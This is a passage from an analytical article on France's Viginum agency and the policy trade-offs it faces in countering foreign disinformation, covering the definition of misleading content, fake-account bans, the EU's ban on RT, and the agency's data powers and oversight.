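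Yet the French definition includes a criterion about content, which must be "manifestly inaccurate or misleading". Brillant says that about 80% of the material is true but exploited, and only about 20% of operations invent anything. To call a true story misleading, an analyst has to make an editorial judgement about its context and emphasis. Dropping the criterion would remove the need to judge content but widen Viginum's reach. An operation must currently meet all four criteria, so without this one the agency could pursue a covert network that spread only accurate, fairly presented reports of police violence.

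The approach also leaves out open influence. Roche said that American accounts in the MAGA movement seldom count as interference, because someone with 60 million followers doesn't need to hide. Emmanuel Lebrun-Damiens of the French foreign ministry described authentic accounts in Africa that insinuated before a summit in Nairobi that France was planning coups. His ministry answers such claims publicly through an account called French Response. Public rebuttal seems the right remedy in a free society, though it means the agency can do least about the speakers with the largest audiences.

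Governments don't always accept that limit. In 2022 the EU banned RT and Sputnik, which were openly owned by the Russian state. The EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT's French channel, citing the channel's support for the invasion of Ukraine. Lahmann and colleagues compare the ban's effect on media freedom to that of an AI system that restricted outlets it had linked to a hostile campaign.

Rules about conduct can also harm people who have good reasons to hide their identity. A French parliamentary report proposed an EU-wide ban on fake accounts, and Roche supports banning them during elections. A Chinese dissident in Paris might use a false name to avoid harassment of the kind OpenAI documented, and a simple ban would treat that person like one of Storm-1516's invented journalists. A narrower rule could target networks in which one operator pretends to be many people and exempt single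 pseudonymous accounts.

France's ethics committee publishes reports on Viginum's work, and the data protection regulator had to approve Viginum's new powers. Viginum could previously collect data only from platforms with more than 5 million monthly visitors. In 2026 the government let it collect data from smaller platforms and keep the data for longer, and in return widened the ethics committee's oversight. A separate law of July 2024 extended the intelligence services' algorithmic surveillance to foreign interference on a trial basis, according to a parliamentary report reproduced in Theatrum Belli's *La transformation du renseignement face aux ruptures du monde*.

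Roche, whom the government appoints, chairs the network that decides what to publish about interference during French elections. He told MPs it was still an open question whether a more independent body should take over for the 2027 presidential election. The case for one is strong, because an announcement that foreigners are helping a candidate could itself change votes, and the government may want that candidate to lose.
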